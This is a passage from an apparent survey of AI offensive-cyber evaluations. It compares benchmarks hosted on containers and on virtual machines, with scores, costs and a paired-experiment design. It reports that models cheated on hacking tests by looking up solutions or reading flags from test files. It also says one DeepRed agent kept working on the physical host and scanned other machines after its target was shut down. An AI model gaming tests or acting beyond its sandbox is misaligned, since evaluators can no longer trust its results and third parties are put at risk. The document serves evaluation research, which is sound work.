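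A network of about twenty computers is still small for a company. The test server had enough memory for many more, so containers did not limit the network's size. A designer could add hundreds of computers, but they would all be copies of the same decoys unless the designer gave them different services, documents and users.

### Web applications in AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* also has 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, each application in its own isolated containers. Liu and colleagues added 36 of the flaws and discovered 18 that were not publicly known. The other 56 were already public. The agent gets only a web address and has to find as many flaws as possible within 150 steps.

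GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of the flaws per attempt, and 28.2% across all three attempts combined. It found only 17 flaws in more than one attempt. Its average doubled to about 32% when it was told which pages were vulnerable, but also being told the type of flaw added only one more percentage point. It did worse on flaws further from the starting page, finding 35% of those two interactions away, such as a login followed by a menu choice, but 11% of those six away.

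The official score also leaves out some real successes. GPT-5.5 found a flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI, that was previously unknown and not on the list of answers. The flaw could let an attacker write files where the program should not allow them, and it exists wherever ComfyUI runs.

### Benchmarks with a single target

Five other benchmarks use containers for smaller tasks. None of them asks the agent to work its way through a company.

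**Cybench** consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard, describes the tasks as professional-level. They include web attacks, cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs. The agent works in a Kali Linux container, and any server a task needs runs in another container. Many of the cryptography tasks would be the same on any computer, because their difficulty is mathematical.

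The top model on Princeton's leaderboard is still one from January 2025, with a score of 25%. AI World reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved everything on the first attempt. Limits on time and money can lower scores considerably. Alias Robotics, which sells a competing model, reports a score of 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 with three attempts and a $40 limit, although the same model had reached about 100% with 30 attempts.

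**CyberGym**, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, is much larger, with 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. In the version that most companies report, the agent receives a description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix. It must write an input that triggers the flaw in the old program but not in the repaired one. A container is enough for this because the test only runs the two versions and checks whether they crash. The agent doesn't have to take control of anything or connect to another computer.

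*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, reports that the best single model scored 17.9% on CyberGym when the benchmark launched in June 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026. The security company TrendAI (2026) reached 97% on August 26 with a system that adds its own software to a model. Among models listed by themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

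depthfirst, another security company, argues that differences near the top no longer mean much. Some failures come from the test itself, for example when a description doesn't match the fix or an agent triggers a different flaw from the intended one. The leaderboard also counts a task as solved if any of an entry's attempts succeeds, so an entry with more attempts has an advantage.

**CVE-Bench** contains 40 critical flaws in real web applications. Its targets run in Docker under Inspect, according to the benchmark directory Steel.dev. One version gives the agent no information about the flaw, and the other gives it a description. The best agent in the original 2025 paper exploited 13% of the flaws. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0* lists 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In April, OpenAI published a chart showing a slightly higher score for GPT-5.5,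 without an exact figure, and added that its own experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward. In January 2026, the benchmark replaced one of its goals, uploading a file, with running commands on the server, so the early and recent scores are not strictly comparable.

**BountyBench** (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sets up 25 systems in Docker with 40 flaws for which companies or open-source projects paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Agents have to find a flaw, exploit one they have been told about, or repair it. In May 2025, agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of the flaws they were told about. Codex exploited the fewest but repaired 90%, while agents that the researchers built scored more evenly on the two tasks. These scores are a year and a half old, and current agents would probably do far better, judging by how much CVE-Bench scores have risen since 2025.

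**The XBOW set**, from the security company of that name, has 104 small web applications, each with a hidden flag. Docker Compose builds and starts them. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents on the set. The agents solved 27–39% of the applications with GPT-4o and 40–49% with GPT-5. The paper's own agent, PentestGPT v2, reached 91% in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5.

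| Benchmark | Tasks | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 25% (o3-mini, a model from January 2025) | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 17.9% (Claude Sonnet 4, June 2025) | 97% (TrendAI, August 2026) |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | 13% (best agent, 2025) | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) |
| BountyBench, exploiting known flaws | 40 | 32.5–67.5% (May 2025) | None newer |
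| XBOW set | 104 | 27–39% (GPT-4o) | 91% (PentestGPT v2, February 2026) |

#### Agents that look up the answer

High scores on public tasks may partly reflect cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited all 1,518 attempts. When models were not warned against cheating, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved it. Models searched the internet for published solutions, read the flag from the test's own files, or looked for clues in the container's metadata. Excluding cheated successes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

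A strict warning reduced cheating but did not stop it. Models then relied less on web searches and more on examining the test's infrastructure. Evaluators therefore have to keep answers out of the agent's reach as well as forbid it to look for them.

*AgentCyberRange* could become easier if agents can look up the routes through its networks. Its prompt lets agents install software from the internet, and the complete set of networks is online for others to use. Checking for a marker file shows that an agent got into a computer, but not whether it worked out the route by itself. A later evaluator could install the tools beforehand and cut off the internet, although a model might still have learned the routes in training.

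Private tasks avoid the problem of published answers. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* uses 100 unpublished web and API tasks, and the best model tested had solved 22 by November 25, 2026. Agents get no source code or hints and have to complete four stages of each attack, so the tasks may be harder than those in the XBOW set. But the result is a reason to doubt that a 91% score on public tasks means agents can break into nine out of ten web applications.

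### From a Linux service to a whole company

Using containers does little to weaken a test of web applications or other Linux services. The recent scores on CVE-Bench and the XBOW set are therefore good evidence that agents can exploit many known kinds of web flaw when someone else has chosen the target.

Success on a single target is much weaker evidence of how an agent will perform on a network. Liu and colleagues also tested PentestGPT v2 on the route through the wiki where the other agents had failed, and it failed too, for much the same reasons. It had solved 91% of the XBOW tasks, which Deng and colleagues say usually take one to three steps. Containers hosted the targets in both tests, so the difference came from the length of the route and the need to search for it. Evaluators can therefore make a test much harder while still using containers.

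Liu and colleagues say they do not evaluate phishing, attacks on Windows domains, abuse of cloud permissions, supply-chain attacks or social engineering. Of these, only the attacks on Windows domains are missing because the network uses containers. A container could run a program that imitates a cloud provider's permission system, or a mail server for phishing. Phishing would also require simulated employees to read the messages, whether the network used containers or virtual machines.

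AI scores on container networks don't measure the chance of taking over a real company. Every network in *AgentCyberRange* has at least one attack route that its designers built and know to work. A real company may have no such route through its Linux servers if it maintains them well, or a much shorter one through Active Directory if it is careless.

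## AI results obtained on virtual machines, and results whose substrate is not stated

In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had repeatedly taken over a Windows domain in Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The test needed virtual machines for its Windows computers. Other researchers have used virtual machines for company networks and for single Linux servers. Some results come from commercial networks whose hosting is not stated, so readers have to infer it from details such as the targets' operating systems.

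### The Zero Energy network

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has three separate Active Directory forests: corporate, management and research.

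The range's defences address weaknesses that intruders often use in Windows networks. Administrators do privileged work on a dedicated workstation, so they have less reason to leave powerful logins in the memory of an ordinary employee's computer. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, which makes it harder for an intruder to alter it or to misuse someone else's login in transit. The range also has endpoint protection.

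The agent begins on a Kali Linux virtual machine that is connected to the network but has no account in any domain. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research domain, which it proves by recovering the password hash of that domain's built-in Administrator account. AISI gave the agents only this goal. A program can check the hash as easily as it can check the flag in a capture-the-flag task, but the hash would also be valuable to a real intruder.

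*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), emphasises that the designers did not plant a weak route in Zero Energy, as they had in AISI's earlier ranges. If every model had failed, AISI could not easily have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable weakness. But a success is stronger evidence than one in a range like *AgentCyberRange*, where the designers know that a route exists.

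### Runs, time and cost

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). By the Wilson method, the true success rate could be as low as 76% for a model that succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and as low as 74% for one that succeeded in 11 of 11. The two models may therefore be equally reliable on this range, but the newer one was clearly faster, taking a little over a third of the time.

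GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have turned all 12 successes into failures. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, nearly three quarters of the 100 million that AISI has allowed in other tests.

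The median run also lasted about three times as long as the five-hour run in the earlier cost example. At that length, server time for the example's mostly Windows network would cost about $9.35 per run instead of $3.17, which is still small compared with $168 for tokens.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. Given the median and fastest times, the 12 runs must have taken more than 130 hours in total. Four days have only 96 hours, so AISI must have run at least two copies of the range at once.

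Besides trying known attacks, the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, this work drew on network protocols, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems, and AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges.

This kind of research depends on access to the real software, so a container range with Samba in place of a Windows domain controller would have been a poor test of it.

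### Which details of the machines are known

According to Zorz's account of AISI's technical report, the attacker machine was a virtual machine, and AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a Windows feature, because it worked badly with nested virtualization. The Windows targets were therefore virtual machines too.

With this feature on, Windows runs a small hypervisor beneath its own kernel and keeps some secrets where that kernel can't read them. This is the only hypervisor on a physical office computer, but in a virtual machine it runs on top of the range's hypervisor, an arrangement called nested virtualization. The same would be true whether the range ran on a physical server that AISI owns or on a rented cloud server, so the remark isn't evidence of which one AISI used.

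| Detail | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker machine was a virtual machine | Disclosed | AISI's technical report |
| The Windows computers were virtual machines | Follows from a disclosure | The problem with nested virtualization |
| Any Linux servers had their own kernels | Inferred | AISI's decision in 2025 not to build its ranges from containers |
| The hypervisor was Proxmox, on AISI's own physical servers | Inferred | The set-up that Ghanem described in February 2025 |

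The last inference is the weakest. Ghanem gave his talk almost two years before the Zero Energy results, and AISI may have changed its equipment in between or used someone else's. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers fully managed ranges, including hosting and the ability to run many copies at once.

#### A defence that virtualization removed

Turning off virtualization-based security also disabled Credential Guard, so an agent that took over a computer in Zero Energy could more easily steal the logins in the computer's memory.

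This may have made some of the intermediate steps easier, but probably not the last one. The hash the agents had to recover is stored in the directory on the research domain's controllers, and Credential Guard doesn't protect the directory.

Virtual machines don't perfectly imitate office computers. Physical computers would have avoided this problem, but an evaluator can't copy them or reset them from snapshots as easily.

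### The head start and the missing defenders

A mistake in the range's router made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. It let the agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach internal services and domain controllers from the attacker machine without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

The agents still had no password for any account. AISI treats their position as assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. AISI deliberately started its 2025 ranges from that position, so the result remains good evidence of what the models can do once inside, but is much weaker evidence that they could have got in. According to Thesis9, the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

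Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system watched the network and responded. A company's security team would have a long time to notice an intruder who experimented on its servers for 15 hours. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection, or kept their access once detected.

The computers' latest security updates were from before September 2026, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Many companies take longer than that to install updates, but the best-maintained ones do not.

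Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, and it has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. This could make it harder to attack than a real network, because an intruder has fewer ways in, or easier, because there is less to explore. A designer can add old systems and simulated users to virtual machines. Cloud login services such as Microsoft's are harder to include, because they run on the provider's computers and AISI kept the range disconnected from the internet.

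AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures the models' ability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve on it.

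### OpenAI's risk rating and Irregular's test

OpenAI gives its GPT-6.2 models its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical". One criterion is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI said its results support the rating.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, says the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This seems to differ from the model's results on Zero Energy, which AISI had described as hardened and which the model solved in every completed run.

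The two findings are compatible if Irregular set a higher standard for "fully hardened". Zero Energy had the faulty router, updates that were months old and no Credential Guard. The model may also have needed the many hours AISI allowed.

Irregular's smaller exercises were clearly easier than Zero Energy. On those that simulate attacks on a network, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On AISI's range, one of the two models always failed and the other always succeeded, a gap that nobody could have predicted from those scores alone.

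On Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra, the newer model, was much better at breaking in but not noticeably better at avoiding detection. An important caveat is that Zero Energy had no active defenders, so it did not test the skill on which the model had improved least.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, an earlier range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the attack route built into the range has 32 steps. A newer version of the model also became the first to complete Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

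Going by Ghanem's account, both ranges probably run on virtual machines. But AISI also credits SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks, so AISI may not have hosted all of them on the set-up Ghanem described.

### DeepRed and single Linux computers

Al-Kaswan and colleagues published DeepRed, a set of ten capture-the-flag challenges, in April 2026. Each challenge is one vulnerable computer, so the agent doesn't have to find its way through a network.

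The researchers chose virtual machines for isolation and to allow kernel exploits. They also chose them because many existing challenges are available only as virtual machine images. All ten challenges came from HackMyVM, a website where people share such images.

Separate kernels mattered little for these ten. The intended routes use faults such as flawed web applications, exposed login keys, careless sudo rules and setuid programs, and no kernel flaw appears in the published descriptions. Containers could have hosted all ten, but using virtual machines saved the labour of rebuilding every downloaded image.

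#### How an attempt works

The attacker machine and the target run in VirtualBox on a private network. The controlling program runs on the physical host and types commands into the attacker machine through a text terminal. It can also search the web, but a filter removes flags and known solutions from the results. After each attempt, the researchers restore the attacker machine from a snapshot and reset the target.

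Al-Kaswan and colleagues scored partial progress because few of the models they tested could finish a challenge. They divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a service, recovering a password or gaining root access. One AI model summarised the log of each attempt, and another marked which checkpoints the agent had reached.

Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best pair of AI models, one summarising and one judging, reached 0.72 with human raters, close to the 0.78 between the humans themselves. Agreement depended heavily on the summariser, and with Grok 4.1 Fast in that role it fell below chance whichever model was the judge.

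#### Scores under a price cap

The study covers ten models that cost no more than $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Each model attempted each challenge three times, with a limit of 60 steps.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35% of the checkpoints on average. MiniMax-M1 came second with 22%, and the weakest model, Nemotron-3 Nano, reached 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the root flag on any of the ten computers.

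These scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The price cap excluded more expensive models, and across all ten models and ten challenges, an attempt cost about 70 cents on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost 240 times as much as that average attempt. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an average of 57 of its 60 steps, so the step limit probably ended many of its attempts. But agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, so a higher step limit alone might not have helped much.

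#### An agent outside its virtual machine

In one run, the researchers shut down the target, but the agent continued on the physical host, scanned the local network and began to probe other computers there. The researchers noticed, stopped the agent and fixed the fault.

The agent's controlling program was already outside the virtual machine, so the agent didn't need to break through the hypervisor. Because a virtual machine confines only what runs inside it, an evaluator who keeps the controlling program on the host also has to restrict what that program can do and which networks it can reach.

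### Windows and Linux networks in Dynamic Cyber Ranges

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, also from April 2026, tests agents on three groups of networks. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI models for security work, and CYBER RANGES, which supplied some of the networks. Both companies therefore benefit if the results look impressive.

Two of the networks are practice labs from the training company Hack The Box. The agent captured all five flags in P.O.O., an Active Directory lab, in 77 minutes. In Dante, which mixes Windows and Linux, it captured 52% of the 27 flags.

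The second group comes from MHBench, an open-source set of networks. The agent had 60 minutes for each of eight networks and captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%. It solved all the small and medium-sized networks.

The networks from CYBER RANGES imitate companies and military organisations and have more than 20 computers in several subnetworks. The agent took over the domain in every network the researchers tried. The scenarios are unpublished, so the agent is unlikely to have learned the solutions in training, but other researchers can't repeat the tests.

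#### Adding AI defenders

The researchers then placed AI agents in some of the networks as defenders. These agents could change settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender. Where the researchers tried several strategies, it gives the results for the most effective one.

| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
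|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 computers | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 computers | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence | All 16 computers | No computers |
| Company | 11 of 13 computers | 45% fewer computers, at a third of the speed |

The study compared a defender on one important computer, a separate defender on every computer, and a single defender with root access to all of them. The last two strategies suit virtual machines, where root can change the firewall and kernel settings.

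The defenders had advantages that a real security team lacks. They had root access to every machine, so they could apply new settings to the whole network at once, and the first round of hardening took no more than 15 minutes. In a company, such sudden changes might stop employees from working, but the range had no employees, so the test did not measure that disruption.

Alias Robotics' smaller model, alias2-mini, defended the MHBench networks as well as Opus 4.6 did. In the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 computers, as many as without a defender.

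These experiments suggest that Zero Energy's results might have been quite different with an active defender. They don't show how different, because the models were older and the defenders unusually powerful.

#### What hosts these networks

MHBench runs on OpenStack, software for private clouds that can host containers as well as virtual machines. One of the defenders has root access to "all virtual machines" in MHBench, so the range's computers are virtual machines. The defender reaches them through SSH, which suggests that most or all of them run Linux.

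Hack The Box doesn't let its customers inspect the labs' hosts. Linux containers could not provide P.O.O.'s Windows domain, or Dante's Windows computers and FreeBSD firewall, so these almost certainly run on virtual machines. Dante's Linux computers could run in containers or on virtual machines. The CYBER RANGES networks also include Windows computers, which an attacker captures by gaining full system rights, so those computers almost certainly run on virtual machines too.

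### Incalmo's networks

MHBench comes from the Incalmo research project, which Singer and colleagues presented in 2025. Incalmo lets a language model choose broad actions, such as scanning a network or taking over a computer, and separate software turns each choice into commands. Models using Incalmo achieved at least some of their goals in nine of MHBench's ten networks. The models of early 2025 mostly failed without it.

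Incalmo's results therefore also come from virtual machines. They measure planning more than technical skill, because the software handles much of the detailed work of each attack. The agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* wrote its own commands, so its 41% is not directly comparable.

### Agents on GOAD

Studies that use Game of Active Directory (GOAD) need virtual machines for its five Windows servers. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) started an agent inside the network and let it work without human help. They tested five language models and found that the agent could take over user accounts in the domain. It adapted its plans, installed missing tools and guessed passwords based on the lab's theme. It also spent a long time on approaches that did not work.

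*PentestJudge* (2025) uses an AI model to assess how an agent conducts an attack. The model reads the record of the attack and answers yes-or-no questions, including whether the agent worked carefully and avoided unnecessary noise. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human experts, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false ones. Such assessment is useful on GOAD, where success alone is little evidence of an agent's skill.

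GOAD's solutions are public, so success there is weaker evidence of an AI's ability to break in than success in an unpublished network such as Zero Energy. But other researchers can build GOAD themselves and check the result, which they can't do with AISI's range.

### Results by substrate

The table combines these results with those from container networks. Every result involving a Windows domain comes from a network that runs on virtual machines or almost certainly contains some. None of the container tests has a Windows domain or targets with separate kernels.

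The scores measure different things, such as captured flags, completed checkpoints and solved runs, so a higher percentage doesn't mean that a test is easier. Scores from different dates are also hard to compare, because models improved greatly during 2026. "Probably" means that the substrate is inferred from the targets' operating systems, how the researchers reach them or the builder's earlier practice.

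| Test | Date | Substrate | Windows domain | Own kernels | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | May 2025 | Containers | No | No | 32.5–67.5% of known flaws exploited |
| CVE-Bench | February 2026 | Containers | No | No | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| XBOW set | February 2026 | Containers | No | No | 91% (PentestGPT v2) |
| Cybench | April 2026 | Containers | No | No | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
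| *AgentCyberRange* | June 2026 | Containers | No | No | 31.7% of targets (GPT-5.5, no hints) |
| CyberGym | August 2026 | Containers | No | No | 97% (TrendAI) |
| Incalmo on MHBench | 2025 | Virtual machines | Probably not | Yes | Some goals in 9 of 10 networks |
| Happe and Cito on GOAD | 2025 | Virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Took over some accounts |
| DeepRed | April 2026 | Virtual machines | No | Yes | 35% of checkpoints (GPT-5.1 Codex Max) |
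| MHBench in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | April 2026 | Virtual machines | Probably not | Yes | 41% of flags |
| P.O.O. | April 2026 | Probably virtual machines | Yes | Probably | 5 of 5 flags |
| Dante | April 2026 | Probably virtual machines, at least in part | Unclear, but five Windows computers | Probably, at least in part | 52% of flags |
| CYBER RANGES networks | April 2026 | Probably virtual machines, at least in part | Yes | Probably, at least in part | Every domain taken over |
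| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Probably virtual machines | Unclear | Probably | 3 of 10 runs (Claude Mythos Preview), later 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | Virtual machines | Yes, in three forests | Yes | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

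## Whether the same test gives a different score on containers and on virtual machines

No published study appears to have run the same AI agent against the same network once in containers and once in virtual machines. General comparisons of the two address other questions. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats the choice as a trade-off between efficiency and isolation.

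Deng and colleagues tested one agent, PentestGPT v2, on both containers and virtual machines, but the tasks were different, so the scores can't be compared. The agent solved up to 91% of the XBOW set in containers. On the virtual machines of Game of Active Directory (GOAD), it took over four of the five Windows servers, while earlier agents had taken over two.

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attack agents from one simulated network to another. The agents were programs that had learned by trial and error, not language models. One of them won 99.1% of its attempts in the simulator where it had trained and 47.4% in a similar one. Such an agent depends on a fixed list of observations and actions, so a new environment easily disrupts it. A language model receives much the same text from a container as from a virtual machine, so it should be less sensitive to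 the change. One of the platforms in the study can host its targets on either containers or virtual machines, but Saika and colleagues don't compare the two.

### Twelve cases on each substrate

Published scores don't show whether the choice of host changes the result. GPT-5.5 captured 31.7% of the targets when Liu and colleagues tested it on containers, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the checkpoints when Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested it on virtual machines. The models, tasks, limits and scoring also differed, so the two percentages can't be meaningfully compared.

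The public set of 12 Linux privilege escalation cases is a closer match. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* ran them in virtual machines. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, ran the same 12 cases in containers, including the awkward one that involves the Docker group. The table compares a small model from each study, before special training or added techniques.

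| | Containers | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Score | 40.8% | 8% |
| Meaning of the score | Share of 120 attempts that succeeded | Share of the 12 cases solved at least once in three attempts |
| Limit on each attempt | 20 rounds | 40 rounds |
| Commands per round | Several if the model wishes | One |
| Text the model can take in at once | 32,000 tokens | About 8,000 tokens |
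| Proof of success | A secret from a file that only root can read | A root shell or root's password |

The container score was five times higher, but nobody can work out from these numbers what effect the containers had, because other conditions also changed. The shorter limit and stricter scoring should have lowered the container score, while the newer model and its longer memory should have raised it.

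The wording of the prompt alone can have a large effect on the score. Normann and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B three prompts, with 240 attempts for each, all on containers. It succeeded in 42.1% of attempts with the most detailed prompt and 21.7% with the shortest.

### Scanners and ready-made attacks

The closest technical comparison used automatic tools instead of an AI agent. In *Evaluation of vulnerability reproducibility in container-based Cyber Range*, Nakata and Otsuka (2020) ran Metasploitable 2 and 3, two practice systems full of known flaws, as virtual machines. They also copied each system's files into a Docker image, leaving out those a container doesn't need, such as boot files. They then ran four vulnerability scanners against both versions and tried 21 modules from Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks and probes.

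All 21 modules worked on both copies, and three of the four scanners ended up with matching results. The fourth, which looks for flaws in web applications, gave different results. On Metasploitable 2, it reported 358 possible ways to slip commands into a database query on the virtual machine and 422 on the container.

Nakata and Otsuka report an overall match of 99.3%. That figure depends on how they counted, because the web scanner's totals can overlap by at most 94%. Containers may not have caused all of the mismatch, since a scanner can return different counts for the same machine on different days.

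The containers matched the virtual machines this closely only after repairs. At first the scanners missed several flaws in the containers, mostly because services that the virtual machine started at boot were not running. An evaluator who converts a range to containers without checking for missing services gives the agent fewer ways in.

The experiment is good evidence that flaws in Linux services persist when the services run in containers. It excluded attacks on the kernel. It also provides little evidence about exploration, because a scanner works through a fixed list and doesn't choose which computer to attack next.

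### Students in two kinds of laboratory

*Docker container-based infrastructure pentesting laboratories for cybersecurity education* (Marchand-Niño and Arias-Ramos, 2026) reports a controlled study of two sections of a cybersecurity course that the researchers taught at a Peruvian university. One section of 21 students practised on containers, and the other, of 28, on virtual machines. Both sections used Kali Linux on their own computers to attack Metasploitable 2 and a deliberately vulnerable web application. The students captured network traffic, broke into services, extracted passwords and attacked websites, and then attempted a challenge that combined several of these skills.

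In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the substrate had no effect.

| Average | Containers | Virtual machines | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to set up the laboratory | 31.6 minutes | 77.3 minutes | Not given |
| Time to start the services | 5.9 minutes | 5.6 minutes | Not given |
| Guided exercises, out of 20 | 9.61 | 9.50 | 0.923 |
| Challenge, out of 20 | 9.33 | 9.14 | 0.959 |

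Containers were much quicker to set up, but the marks were almost the same. The groups were small and the marks varied widely, so the choice of host could still have affected the marks. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in exercise marks runs from about 2.3 points in favour of virtual machines to 2.5 points in favour of containers. An effect of a tenth of the scale could easily have gone unnoticed.

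The students were also not assigned at random. Each class section used either containers or virtual machines, so any difference in ability or experience between the sections would affect the result. Marchand-Niño and Arias-Ramos report that some students in the container group struggled with the command line, which may have hidden an advantage of containers, whereas an AI agent works through a command line on both.

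The study marked students' work against a rubric to measure what they had learned, whereas an intrusion test measures whether an agent reaches its goal. The students had only one vulnerable system and one web application to attack, so the exercises didn't involve moving through a network. At most, the result suggests that ordinary attacks on Linux services are about equally hard for a person on containers and on virtual machines.

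### When a container range leaves out part of an attack

All of these comparisons used attacks that containers can host. A larger difference may come from attacks they can't.

Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. Seven take place on Linux servers, and the agent has a 95% chance of completing each. The other three are exploiting a kernel flaw, stealing a login from the memory of a Windows workstation, and using that login to take over a domain controller. The agent's chance of completing all seven Linux steps is 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

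A designer who rebuilds this network in containers can remove the last three steps or replace them with other Linux steps. The table shows three agents that are equally good at the seven Linux steps but differ in how good they are at the last three. It assumes that each agent has an 80% chance of completing each replacement step.

| Agent's chance at each of the three steps | Virtual machines, all ten steps | Containers, three steps removed | Containers, three steps replaced |
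|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 70% | 36% |
| 80% | 36% | 70% | 36% |
| 99% | 68% | 70% | 36% |

Removing the steps raises the weakest agent's score to almost eight times what it is on the full network, but barely changes the strongest agent's. Replacing the steps raises the weakest agent's score from 9% to 36% and lowers the strongest agent's from 68% to 36%. Only the middle agent's score stays the same, because the new steps happen to be as hard for it as the old ones.

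The container range also gives all three agents the same score, so an evaluator comparing them on it would see no difference. Real models can differ in this way, as in *ExploitGym*, where Claude Mythos Preview led on the container targets and GPT-5.5 led on the kernel.

Removing steps can also lower a score if those steps form a second route to the same goal. An agent with a 70% chance on the Linux route and a 50% chance on a separate Windows route succeeds 85% of the time when it can try both, but 70% of the time without the Windows route.

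These figures apply when the steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each. A real agent can often retry, which would raise most of the figures. But long attacks fail much more often than their individual stages. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites an evaluation in which agents averaged 0.41 on the separate stages of an attack, while fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of whole attacks.

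### A paired experiment

To measure only the effect of using containers or virtual machines, an evaluator could build the same Linux-only network with each and run the same agent on both. The attack route should contain no kernel flaws, so that every step is possible in both networks.

The evaluator could build the virtual machines first and copy their files into container images, as Nakata and Otsuka did, or generate both forms from one description. *NASimEmu* (2023) presents a tool that turns a simulated network into virtual machines with a single command, and a similar tool could also produce containers. The two networks need the same addresses, accounts, running services and checking program. Before the agent tries the attack, a script should carry it out in full on both networks to confirm that it works.

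The attacker machine should be the same kind in both halves of the experiment, so that only the targets change. Each target also needs enough memory and processor time that neither network slows the agent down. The Terminal-Bench team calibrated the resource limits in version 4.0 of its benchmark by first running the tasks with ample memory and processor time. This version, which also includes repairs to the tasks, had fewer timeouts and errors than the previous one.

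The model, prompt, tools and limits must stay fixed. The evaluator should also do the container and virtual-machine runs in random order, so that any change in the model provider's service affects both equally.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, got different results from identical runs of the same agent, even with the models' sampling randomness set to zero. In one programming task, the agent's first 93 tokens were the same in two runs. It then searched a single file in one run and failed, and searched a whole directory in the other and succeeded.

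#### How many runs a 10-point difference needs

Suppose the agent's true success rate is 30% on one substrate and 40% on the other. For a single network, the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reduces to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

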